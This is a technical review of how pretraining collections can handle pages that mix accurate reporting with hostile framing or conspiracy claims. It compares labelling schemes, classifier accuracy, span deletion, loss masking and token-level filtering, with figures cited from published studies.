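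Overall accuracy at detecting hate speech barely changed. RoBERTa's accuracy at detecting misinformation, averaged over true and false items, fell from 88.8% to 86.0% after training on right-leaning Reddit posts and to 87.8% after training on left-leaning ones.

The models' scores also varied with the group that the hate speech targeted. On hate speech against Black people, the model trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning news model scored 86.2 and the right-leaning Reddit model scored 86.9. The models trained on left-leaning text were also stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient about misinformation from left-leaning ones, while the models trained on right-leaning text did the opposite.

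These gaps are small, and the pattern has exceptions. The model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men, which right-leaning models were expected to detect better. Each model also trained on text from only one side, whereas mixed pages make up an unknown and probably small share of a normal collection. And partisan news is usually neither hateful nor conspiratorial. Still, the experiment shows that slanted text can change a model's judgements even after a filter has removed the abuse, the same situation a curator faces with a polished fringe page.

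More recent studies cover parts of this chain. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared models' positions on eight policy issues with those in their training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This correlation can't show that changing a collection would change the model. The pretraining collections themselves correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would match another model's training data almost as well as its own. For a curator, the 0.96 suggests that ordinary filtering does little to alter political slant, because the collections had gone through different filters and still leaned the same way on nearly every issue. The least filtered collections did differ from the others in how strongly they leaned on some issues.

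*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found a similar partisan gap without any retraining. The researchers gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them look for hate speech against political groups. With the two larger models, each persona was more sensitive to hate speech against its own side. With a smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more hate speech whichever side it targeted. A curator who uses a language model as a filter should therefore test whether the model applies the same standard to different groups.

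### The case for filtering less

Some researchers argue that developers should keep more bad text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reason that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content, varying the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points.

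More 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic, and it also made toxicity easier to detect from their internal activations. The team then tried several ways to reduce toxic output, including steering and preference training. Steering shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxic text while the model writes. Preference training trains the model further on preferred and rejected answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of test prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Lower scores are better.

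| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

After every treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was less toxic than the one that had not. But strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the other model's, so the last row overstates its advantage. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the other model under strong steering, because the damage was about the same. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic on ToxiGen (8 against 20) but not on RealToxicityPrompts (14 against 13). The comparison after preference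 training doesn't have this problem, since the two models' prediction losses were nearly equal (2.73 and 2.71).

The experiment scored outputs with Perspective API, so its results cover open abuse but not bias in calm language. The team also treated C4 as the clean baseline, although The Washington Post's analysis makes it likely that C4 contains mixed pages, so both models were probably trained on some. To apply the idea to framing, researchers would need labelled examples of hateful or conspiratorial framing without toxic words. They would also have to check whether a model represents such framing clearly enough to be steered away from it. Li and colleagues leave features other than toxicity to future work.

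Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) claim more broadly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They took random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, which kept between about half and 2.1% of the text. The models could train on the same text many times, so a small filtered version did not limit how long they could train.

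The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computing power was limited, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. For the smallest models, it never beat all five. The larger models could learn something even from added documents whose words were in random order.

They then estimated that the same would hold for a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens once training used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest training run they cite. They also cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030. The estimate extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full collection, and it compares unfiltered text with only one of the filters. The paper's results favour filtering until developers have that much computing power.

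The measure of success matters more for mixed pages. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss, which is lower when a model correctly predicts a hostile generalisation after a court report. Training on unfiltered text could therefore achieve a lower loss and still produce a more biased model. They did not test for bias or toxicity.

The researchers acknowledge that false statements could harm even a large model and that Common Crawl contains conspiracy theories, but they argue that such content is fairly rare. To check, they searched for documents on exam questions in four subjects and used a language model to judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In world religions, college biology and medical genetics, supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at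 least 12 to 1. Fringe sites write far more about vaccines, elections and crime than about these subjects, and the balance on those topics could be much worse. The check would also miss framing that relies on accurate facts.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical model of why large models tolerate bad text. It has k tasks, some useful and some not, and each task has its own kind of input. A model with capacity r can at best reach an error of

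σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ + noise

where each σ measures the strength of one component of the combined tasks, from strongest to weakest. If r is smaller than k, the model has to leave some components out, and bad tasks can crowd out good ones. Once r reaches k, only the noise remains, and the bad tasks no longer interfere.

The result assumes that the inputs of different tasks don't overlap, so the model can always identify the task from its input. Random strings of letters meet that condition because they look nothing like ordinary prose, but mixed pages don't, because a copied court report reads the same on a fringe site as on the agency's own. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 such reports that the model can't distinguish, and 50 of them continue with a hostile generalisation. The model minimises its loss by giving that continuation a probability of 5%. A larger model will estimate the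 5% more accurately, but going lower would increase its loss unless someone changes the text.

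## Marking facts, framing and cited reporting inside a page

A whole-document filter needs only one label per page. To delete, rewrite or tag part of a page, a curator needs labels on individual passages, and any labeling mistake carries over into that step. For example, if software labels the prison terms on the burglary page as hostile, a deletion step will remove them.

### Six labels for a mixed page

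The scheme below separates the kinds of passage that a curator would want to treat differently.

| Label | What it marks | On the example page | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded fact | An accurate, checkable statement in neutral wording | The charges, the evidence and the verdict | 220 |
| Attributed quotation | Words that the page credits to someone else | The judge quoting a threat | 20 |
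| Joined sentence | A fact and some framing in the same sentence | The prison terms with hostile phrases attached | 40 |
| Hostile wording | The writer's own attack on a group | The generalisation about the ethnic group | 80 |
| Conspiracy claim | An allegation that people are secretly deceiving the public | The complaint about the press | 40 |
| Citation of outside reporting | A link to another outlet's report, or a mention of it | The link to the news agency | 0 |

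The link has no tokens because its address is in the page's code, outside the visible text. Text-extraction software may discard such addresses, so a curator should label citations before extraction. Otherwise the link that refutes the press complaint may never reach the model.

A labeller can recognise hostile wording by reading it, but needs an agency report or court record to confirm that a defendant was sentenced to six years. Conspiracy claims also need checking, since some are true. The label should therefore record what kind of claim the passage makes, and a separate note should record whether the evidence supports it.

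Each quotation needs a note on the writer's attitude toward it. The court report repeats the threat as evidence. Another writer might quote the same threat to endorse it, which is framing, or to condemn it, which is counter-speech.

When a sentence joins a fact to a hostile phrase, the labeller should mark the phrase as well as the whole sentence. If hostile phrases take up 12 of a sentence's 40 tokens, marking them lets a curator remove those 12 and keep the prison terms the sentence reports. Otherwise, the curator has to keep or remove the whole sentence. None of the six labels captures framing that comes from the choice of which facts to include.

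### Pages about hate and pages that promote it

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into three classes. Safe pages have nothing to do with a harm, Topical pages discuss it neutrally, and Toxic pages promote it. They gave each page a separate label for each of five harms, including "hate and violence" and "ideological harm", which covers conspiracy theories and health disinformation. A history of race riots is Topical for hate and violence, while a page that urges hatred of an ethnic group is Toxic.

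The team wrote a long prompt, called TTP, that has OpenAI's GPT-4o assign these labels. They tested it on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. They then used TTP to label 253,000 other pages and trained HarmFormer on them, a much smaller classifier that takes up to 1,024 tokens. The table shows how well each tool identified Toxic pages.

| Harm | TTP precision | TTP recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
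| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the five | 87% | 79% | 88% | 81% |
| Hate and violence | 73% | 61% | 59% | 44% |
| Ideological harm | 80% | 57% | 64% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 87% | 92% | 88% |

Both tools did well on sexual content and much worse on the two harms that matter for mixed pages. HarmFormer missed more than half of the pages that promote hate or violence. HarmFormer's scores measure agreement with the prompt, because the prompt also labelled its test pages. The prompt's scores may be too high, since the team refined it to do better on the 491 pages.

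Most of HarmFormer's false positives were what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which describe a hateful act or repeat a hateful statement without endorsing it. These pages name the same groups and use the same words as hateful pages but differ in who is speaking and why, which is harder to detect than vocabulary. The prompt often mislabeled one kind of page as the other, and HarmFormer was trained on those labels.

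Reporting pages are also far more common than Toxic ones. When labeled with the prompt, 3.5% of FineWeb pages are Topical for hate and violence and 0.3% are Toxic, or 3,500 Topical pages and 300 Toxic ones in every 100,000. At a recall of 44%, HarmFormer would catch 132 of the Toxic pages. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the Topical pages, those 175 false positives would outnumber the Toxic pages it caught.

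HarmFormer would ideally label the example page Toxic for both hate and ideological harm, but those labels wouldn't show where the framing is. A curator could run the classifier on each passage separately, but the court reporting would then look like a reporting page, the kind HarmFormer most often misclassifies. Splitting the page could also separate the threat from the words that attribute it to someone else.

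### Grading how hostile a passage is

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, graded severity instead of sorting text into classes. They worked with old books and newspapers that are out of copyright, and scored each text on five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. The scale has four levels:

- **0:** The text mentions a stereotype or violence objectively, without promoting it.
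- **1:** The text implies a biased belief or hints at violence.
- **2:** The text clearly expresses bias, but without aggression or any effort to spread it.
- **3:** The text promotes hatred, calls for violence or argues persuasively for a stereotype.

On the example page, the court reporting should score 0 for race and origin, and the hostile generalisation should probably score 3. The press complaint would score 0 on all five dimensions, because none of them covers conspiracy claims.

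The team first scored a small sample by hand, then compared those scores with the scores from three language models of the time. Claude 3 Haiku tended to score too high and refused most often, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1 came closest to the human scores.

One of the test texts resembled a mixed page. It was an old newspaper report that four Native American men had wrecked a grocery store, and it described them in derogatory terms. The human annotators gave it 0 for race, 2 for origin and 0 for violence. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama gave it 3, 3 and 2, GPT-3.5 gave it 3, 0 and 2, and Claude refused. Elsewhere in the paper, the human score for origin is 0, so the reference answer was inconsistent. The team later merged race and origin into one dimension.

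Llama then scored two million texts, and the team trained a small classifier called Celadon on about 641,000 of them. On race and origin, Celadon matched Llama's score 95% of the time. That figure overstates how well Celadon works, because 92% of the test texts had a score of 0. The team therefore also reported a weighted accuracy, the average of the accuracies on texts scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. It was 73% for race and origin and between 70% and 75% on every dimension. Of the texts Llama scored 3 for race and origin, Celadon gave 64% a 3 and 21% a 0.

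Celadon's advantage is speed. On one graphics processor, it scored 100,000 texts in five minutes, while Llama took 205 minutes. At those rates, a billion texts would take Celadon about 35 days and Llama nearly four years. Arnett and colleagues used Celadon to find the texts that needed processing by a larger model, and used severity thresholds to decide how to treat them.

All the models tested reacted strongly to any description of violence. An existing toxicity classifier gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 to an old newspaper report of a man who attacked his mother with a razor. For crime stories, a curator should keep the violence score separate from the hostility scores, or accurate court reporting will look hateful.

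### Finding loaded phrases

Propaganda researchers have developed labels for phrases that use techniques such as loaded language, name-calling, appeals to fear and flag-waving. For *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026), nine annotators marked 3,922 spans in 1,266 Indian news articles, using a list of 20 techniques. Smears were the most common, making up 22% of the spans.

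Most studies in this field report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hypothetical classifier that missed the press complaint has 80% precision and 67% recall, which gives an F1 of 0.73. Afroz and colleagues also gave partial credit to a predicted span that overlapped a correct one.

Their best result on the Indian articles was an average F1 of 0.41, from a 24-billion-parameter model they trained on labelled examples. The same approach scored 0.24 on PTC, an older set of news articles widely used as a benchmark. A second method, in which the model writes out its reasoning before marking spans, scored up to 0.36 on the Indian articles and 0.20 on PTC.

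*Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) cites much higher scores, including 0.62 for the best system in the 2020 competition that introduced PTC. That competition had separate tasks for finding the passages and naming the techniques in them. Afroz and colleagues used their own measure to test two teams' systems from the competition on PTC, and those systems scored only 0.09 and 0.17. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable.

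People also disagree about where a loaded passage starts and ends. In a test on 20 articles, including deliberately ambiguous cases, the Indian study's annotators agreed at an F1 of 0.63. A model that scored much higher on such cases would probably be reproducing one annotator's habits.

Sentence labels are easier to get right. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English and Arabic text labelled for 23 techniques. A small model trained on the data scored 0.735 at deciding whether an English sentence contained any technique. GPT-5 scored 0.657 without training examples, and giving every sentence the more common label scored 0.419. Scores generally fell when models had to name the techniques and were usually lowest when they had to mark the spans.

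A curator needs to know that a phrase is framing, but not whether it is a smear or name-calling. It therefore makes sense to classify sentences first and look for exact phrases only in sentences that combine fact and framing. Most of these results come from small or older models, so the best current models may do better, at a higher cost per page.

### Conspiracy claims without loaded words

The list of 20 techniques has no label for conspiracy claims. An annotator could put the press complaint under "doubt" or "smears", but those labels also fit a justified attack on a badly sourced news story. The list also has no label for treating a lack of evidence as proof of a cover-up, or for citing a genuine report to support something it doesn't show.

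Other researchers label the parts of a conspiracy story. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026) describes more than 4,100 Reddit posts in which annotators marked the actor, the action, the effect, the victim and the evidence. These parts also appear in ordinary news. One post that annotators judged not conspiratorial has all five parts but describes no secret plot. It cites a report that Germany had upset other EU countries by securing a disproportionate share of vaccines.

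Marking these parts therefore can't replace a judgement about whether the writer believes in a plot, and people find that judgement hard. Of the Reddit posts, 18% were labelled "can't tell". For *Conspiracy Frame* (2026), 13 students labelled Telegram messages as conspiratorial or not. Their average agreement was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Subjective sentences

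Some tools separate opinion from factual statement, which might be a simpler way to find framing. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that highlights the subjective sentences in a news article. Its classifier has an F1 of 0.78 in English, 0.87 in Turkish and 0.74 in German.

Performance can be much worse in a language without training examples. Fasulo, Babboni and Tedeschini (*AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025*, 2025) took first place in Greek in a 2025 competition with a score of only 0.51. The competition provided only 821 English sentences for training, according to *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025).

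Subjectivity also doesn't fully match framing. "The newspapers agreed not to cover this trial" is false and conspiratorial, but it reads like a statement of fact. The judge's opinion of the burglary is subjective, but it is part of the court reporting. A subjectivity score is most useful for finding sentences where an opinion interrupts a factual statement.

### Labels for sites and labels for articles

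Labelling every passage in a large collection takes a lot of work, so a curator may want an easier way to choose which pages to examine. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) describes how software can combine small pieces of evidence, such as bias or persuasion techniques, into a credibility score for a piece of content or its source.

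Site labels take the least work, since one label covers thousands of pages. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a set of questions about each news outlet and trained a classifier on the answers to rate the outlet's factuality as low, mixed or high. The classifier was right for 80.6% of outlets, while always answering "high" would have been right for 57.1%. It did better on popular and American outlets, so it is probably less accurate on small fringe sites. Afroz and colleagues describe the older practice of giving every article its outlet's label as highly noisy.

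Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, worked in the other direction, from articles to sites. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 sites and had Llama 3.3 make four judgements about each article:

- whether it was factual, misleading or a mixture, based on evidence from a web search
- whether it was politically biased
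- whether it used propaganda techniques
- whether its title misrepresented its content

They gave recent articles more weight and used the totals to rate each site's credibility as low, medium or high. The ratings matched those of the website Media Bias/Fact Check 88.4% of the time. GPT-5.5, which rated each site from at most five articles, matched 58.9%. Without the extra weight for recent articles, the team's method matched 83.4%.

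The errors show why a site label can mislead a curator. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Fox News as low in credibility, but the dataset contained only one Fox News article, which was factual and neutral, so the method rated the site highly credible. That is an error as a rating of the site, but a curator deciding about that one article would want to keep it. None of the errors the team examined involved a site with eight or more articles, so the team recommends using more than eight per site.

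Article labels can also help find mixed pages. An article that is at least partly factual but uses propaganda techniques is a good candidate for passage labels. An article with sound text and a deceptive title, like the USA Today story copied on Freedom Daily, may need only a new headline. The bias label deserves less trust, because Llama 3.3 was right only 64% of the time on a separate set of articles labelled biased or neutral.

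### Checking the labels

As a first check, at least two people should label the same pages independently. Low agreement means the instructions are unclear or the category is vague. In a study by Eldifrawi and colleagues, three annotators labelled 100 articles. The average correlation between them was 0.90 for deceptive titles, 0.87 for factuality, 0.76 for bias and 0.75 for propaganda. Their judgements were most consistent when they had something to compare against, such as a title with its article.

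The second check is a held-out set of labelled pages that nobody used to train or adjust the software. These should be mixed pages, because detectors often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In Eldifrawi and colleagues' tests, a propaganda classifier scored 0.92 on the dataset it was trained on, 0.71 on PTC and 0.62 on memes. The pages should also come from sites that are not in the training data, or the classifier may score well by recognising a site's house style.

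The set also has to be large enough. Mendu and colleagues' test set had only 43 pages that promoted hate or violence, so the prompt's 61% recall has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

The third check is to count errors separately for each kind of passage that software tends to misclassify. The figures below are invented, and every passage in them is harmless.

| Kind of passage | Passages tested | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
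| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reporting | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| Attributed quotations | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Counter-speech | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Text in minority dialects | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All passages | 4,400 | 160 | 3.6% |

This classifier would remove almost a third of quotations and much of the writing that opposes hatred, even though its overall error rate looks acceptable. On a mixed page, the quotations are often words that a reporter recorded in court or at a press conference.

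Passages in dialect should be counted separately because filters can remove a group's writing along with the abuse aimed at it. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier findings that blocking pornographic content also reduced African American English in training data. People who speak a dialect should label the test passages written in it, since an outsider may mistake a friendly use of a word for an insult.

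## Removing or masking the hostile passages

Once a curator has labelled the passages on a mixed page, the simplest treatment is span-level filtering, which means taking out the hostile passages and training on the rest. Software can delete the text, replace it with a placeholder, or leave it on the page but exclude it from the training loss, which researchers call loss masking.

### Three operations

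An invented sentence from the burglary article reads, "The brothers, [hostile phrase], got six years." Labelling software has marked the hostile phrase as a span.

The software deletes the span by cutting the marked tokens and joining the text on either side. The model then trains on "The brothers got six years", with nothing to show that text was removed.

The software can replace the marked tokens with a placeholder, a special token that has no other use. It should also exclude the placeholder from the loss. Otherwise, the model would learn to write placeholders, and to predict them after the names of groups that hostile writers often discuss.

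Loss masking leaves the page intact and gives each token a weight of 0 inside the marked span and 1 outside it. The model processes the whole page and predicts every token as usual, and the software multiplies each token's loss by its weight before adding up the total. The model is therefore not trained to predict the hostile phrase, but it still has the phrase as context when it predicts "got six years".

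| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The whole page | Every token |
| Deletion | The page without the span | The remaining tokens |
| Placeholder | The page with a visible gap | The remaining tokens |
| Loss masking | The whole page | The tokens outside the span |

### The example page after filtering

Imagine a filter that scores one sentence at a time. Across many pages like the burglary article, it catches 90% of the pure framing, wrongly flags 5% of the court reporting, and flags every joined sentence. An average page then looks like this:

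| Passage | Tokens | Flagged | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court reporting | 240 | 12 | 228 |
| Joined sentences | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Hostile generalisation and press complaint | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Whole page | 400 | 160 | 240 |

Deleting the flagged sentences leaves 12 tokens of framing and cuts its share of the page from 30% to 5%. It also removes 52 tokens of text that carries facts, including the prison terms, whereas discarding the whole page would have removed all 280.

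Most of that loss comes from the joined sentences, and marking only their hostile phrases would avoid it.

A catch rate of 90% is optimistic, though, because a toxicity classifier would probably miss all 40 tokens of the press complaint. If the filter caught 90% of the hostile generalisation and nothing else in the framing, 48 of the 276 tokens left on the page, or 17%, would still be framing. The page would then consist mainly of a court report and an allegation that the press had hidden the trial.

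Developers already cut parts of pages to improve text quality. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes bad lines where possible instead of rejecting whole pages, because a standard set of page-level filters had discarded 44.8% of the text. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) notes that finer filtering is more precise but takes far more computing power, and that crude rules, such as removing every line with the word "javascript", sometimes discard valuable text. Both papers deal with clutter, which is much easier to recognise than hostile framing.

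### Dolma's sentence filter

*Dolma* (2024) describes the best-documented attempt to delete hostile sentences from a large collection, in this case the three-trillion-token English collection behind the early OLMo models. The developers trained two small classifiers on a public dataset of toxic comments, one to detect hate and the other obscene or sexual content. They used these to score each sentence from Common Crawl between 0 and 1, and deleted those above a threshold.

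Dolma's developers compared two thresholds for their toxicity filter. A lenient threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, while a strict one of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on benchmarks, but the developers chose the lenient threshold because the strict one would have left the corpus short of its target size. Their quality, toxicity and duplicate filters rarely removed the same text, so the losses added up.

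These comparisons used models with 1.2 billion parameters and tests of general ability, such as choosing a sensible ending for a description. They don't show whether the models became less hateful or lost facts that had appeared next to the hate.

Dolma replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders on pages that had five or fewer of them, and discarded pages that had more. A curator could use a similar rule for mixed pages, repairing those with a few hostile spans and discarding those that are mostly hostile. Dolma found no difference in performance between placeholders and deletion, but placeholders affected only 0.02% of pages, so the test was unlikely to detect one.

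*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the web filtering for a later collection in the series. Its main account lists a blocklist for spam and adult sites, rules for pages and sentences, and classifiers for topic and quality, but no toxicity classifier for sentences.

The later collection does delete spans, but to remove duplicates, which can affect copied journalism. Its developers removed repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy. The 240 tokens of court reporting on the example page come to roughly 1,000 bytes, so a verbatim copy would be long enough to be removed. If the software removes the fringe site's copy, only the framing and the joined sentences remain on that page. If it removes the agency's copy instead, the reporting remains in the collection only alongside the framing.

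The same can happen to whole pages. When several pages were nearly identical, the developers kept the most recently crawled one, regardless of who had published it. A curator who removes duplicates should therefore keep the original publisher's copy where possible.

### Masked loss and unlikelihood loss

The OLMo experiments by Wang and colleagues tested loss masking and a harsher alternative. They call their method SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. For a page of n tokens, the loss is

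L = −Σ [lᵢ · f(xᵢ) + (1 − lᵢ) · ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)]

- Σ means adding up the bracket for every position i from 1 to n.
- xᵢ is the token at position i, and x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ are all the tokens before it.
- lᵢ is the token's label, which is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for any other.
- p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives the token after reading the earlier ones.
- f(xᵢ) determines how training treats a high-risk token.

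For an ordinary token, lᵢ is 0, so only the usual loss remains. For a high-risk token, lᵢ is 1, so only f counts. The masked form sets f(xᵢ) = 0. The unlikelihood form sets

f(xᵢ) = ln(1 − p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

which penalises the model for giving the token a high probability. The table shows how much one token adds to the loss in each case.

| Probability the model gives the token | Ordinary loss | Masked loss | Unlikelihood loss |
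| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 2.30 |

Unlikelihood loss is largest for tokens the model already expects, so labelling mistakes do more harm than they do with masking. If a filter flags the whole joined sentence about the prison terms, masking only prevents the model from learning the six-year figure from that sentence, while unlikelihood training trains it to assign "six" a lower probability.

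### What SLUNG did to toxicity

For the masked version, the team masked everything in the Reddit documents that Dolma's sentence classifier rated as possibly or definitely toxic, about 115 million of the 212 million tokens. For the unlikelihood version, they penalised only the 34 million definitely toxic tokens and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalising both had made the model slightly worse.

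With both versions of masking, the model produced significantly less toxic text than one trained in the ordinary way on the same documents. It was also better at recognising toxicity. Training on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences, which amounts to sentence deletion, had brought no such improvement.

The unlikelihood version had a side effect, which showed up in measurements of perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better). The newly trained models predicted ordinary Dolma text equally well, but they differed on harmless Reddit text that none of them had seen.

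| Model | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
| --- | --- |
| Original OLMo | 18.78 |
| Non-toxic sentences only | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training on everything | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 17.91 |

Penalising toxic sentences seems to have pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general. On mixed pages, the same penalty might make a model worse at writing about crime or about the ethnic group, since the text around the hostile passages covers those subjects.

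In shorter runs with 20 million to 320 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents, recognition kept improving under masking as the number of these tokens grew. Toxic output also rose, but much less than under ordinary training. Each of these runs used a single random seed. Both SLUNG versions also kept their advantage after training to follow instructions.

But the team applied SLUNG only at the end of pretraining, and a model trained this way from the beginning might behave differently.

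### Learning facts without the words beside them

Wang and colleagues' experiment on fictitious authors comes closer to the problem of the joined sentences. In the SLUNG versions, they treated the fictitious authors' names as high-risk to test whether the model could learn the facts without learning to write the names. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
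| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original OLMo | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model was copying the names from the questions. The masked model learned to write "he" or "she", or left out the subject. Its share of fully correct replies rose by 17.3 percentage points, about 70% of the 24.7-point gain from ordinary training.

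If masking works on hostile phrases as it did on names, a model would learn most of the facts in the joined sentences while rarely repeating the phrases. But the experiment had exact labels because the team knew every name in advance. It also used fine-tuning on a small dataset, where each fact is far more prominent than the details of one burglary trial would be in a pretraining collection.

### Masked text still affects the model

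A masked passage remains part of the context for everything after it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, Kosireddy and Lucas (2025) tested whether masking keeps a small GPT-2 model from memorizing text in a collection of company emails. They added the same invented signature to 100 emails, then prompted the trained model with the start of it. The model completed the signature every time when trained without masking and never when trained with it.

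The researchers then inserted an odd three-word phrase into 100 emails and put a watermark sentence at the end of each. With the phrase masked, the model never wrote it unprompted in 100 samples. But when the researchers typed the phrase, the model produced the watermark 89% of the time, compared with 75% without masking. Similarly, a model might never write a masked slur unprompted, yet still continue in the manner of a fringe site when a user types it.

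Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured the harm that bad tokens do as context. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training collection with wrong words that fitted the text before them, and models trained on the result became worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss at exactly the replaced positions left a GPT-2 model slightly worse than no masking did, and a SmolLM2 model about the same. Keeping the loss and attaching a signal to each replaced token to mark it as unreliable undid about 40% of the damage.

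The wrong words in that study didn't fit the text after them. Hostile passages usually fit what follows because the same writer put the two together, so they should harm general prediction less. Still, a curator can't assume that a masked passage has no effect.

### Filtering medical knowledge token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the largest test of span-level filtering, but they targeted medical knowledge rather than hostile passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they tried to stop models from learning medicine while preserving nearby subjects such as biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

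They first needed to label individual tokens. They ran text through Gemma 2, an open Google model, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. Language models described the features and picked out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so that it covered whole phrases as well as single medical terms.

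Labelling an entire pretraining collection this way would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a cheaper classifier on the labels. It combines two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because whether a word like "virus" is medical or computing-related can depend on the text on both sides. Its F1 on web pages was 0.89. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse as filters. This is encouraging for filtering hostile framing, because sentence labels are easier to get right there.

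The researchers then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They compared discarding medical documents, masking the loss on medical tokens, and replacing those tokens with placeholders. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medicine.

With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, a compute slowdown of about 7,000 times. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

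Placeholders also worked better than masking. When the researchers trained the largest models on medical text to restore the lost ability, the placeholder model needed about four times as much text as the masked one. The masked model had processed the medical passages during pretraining and evidently retained something from them.

When Rathi and Radford flipped a small share of labels at random, the slowdown from filtering dropped sharply. They could compensate for a poor classifier by flagging more text and training a larger model, which can learn the wanted subjects from whatever remains. That remedy suits biology, which thousands of other pages explain, but not the outcome of a local trial, which the model may have only one chance to learn.

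### Why hostility is harder to filter than medicine

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The placeholder model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

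This seems to conflict with the finding that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. The researchers argue that a model can spot a medical question because the question contains words the model has rarely seen in training. But toxic text uses words that also appear in harmless contexts, so the model has to judge how the writer is using them.

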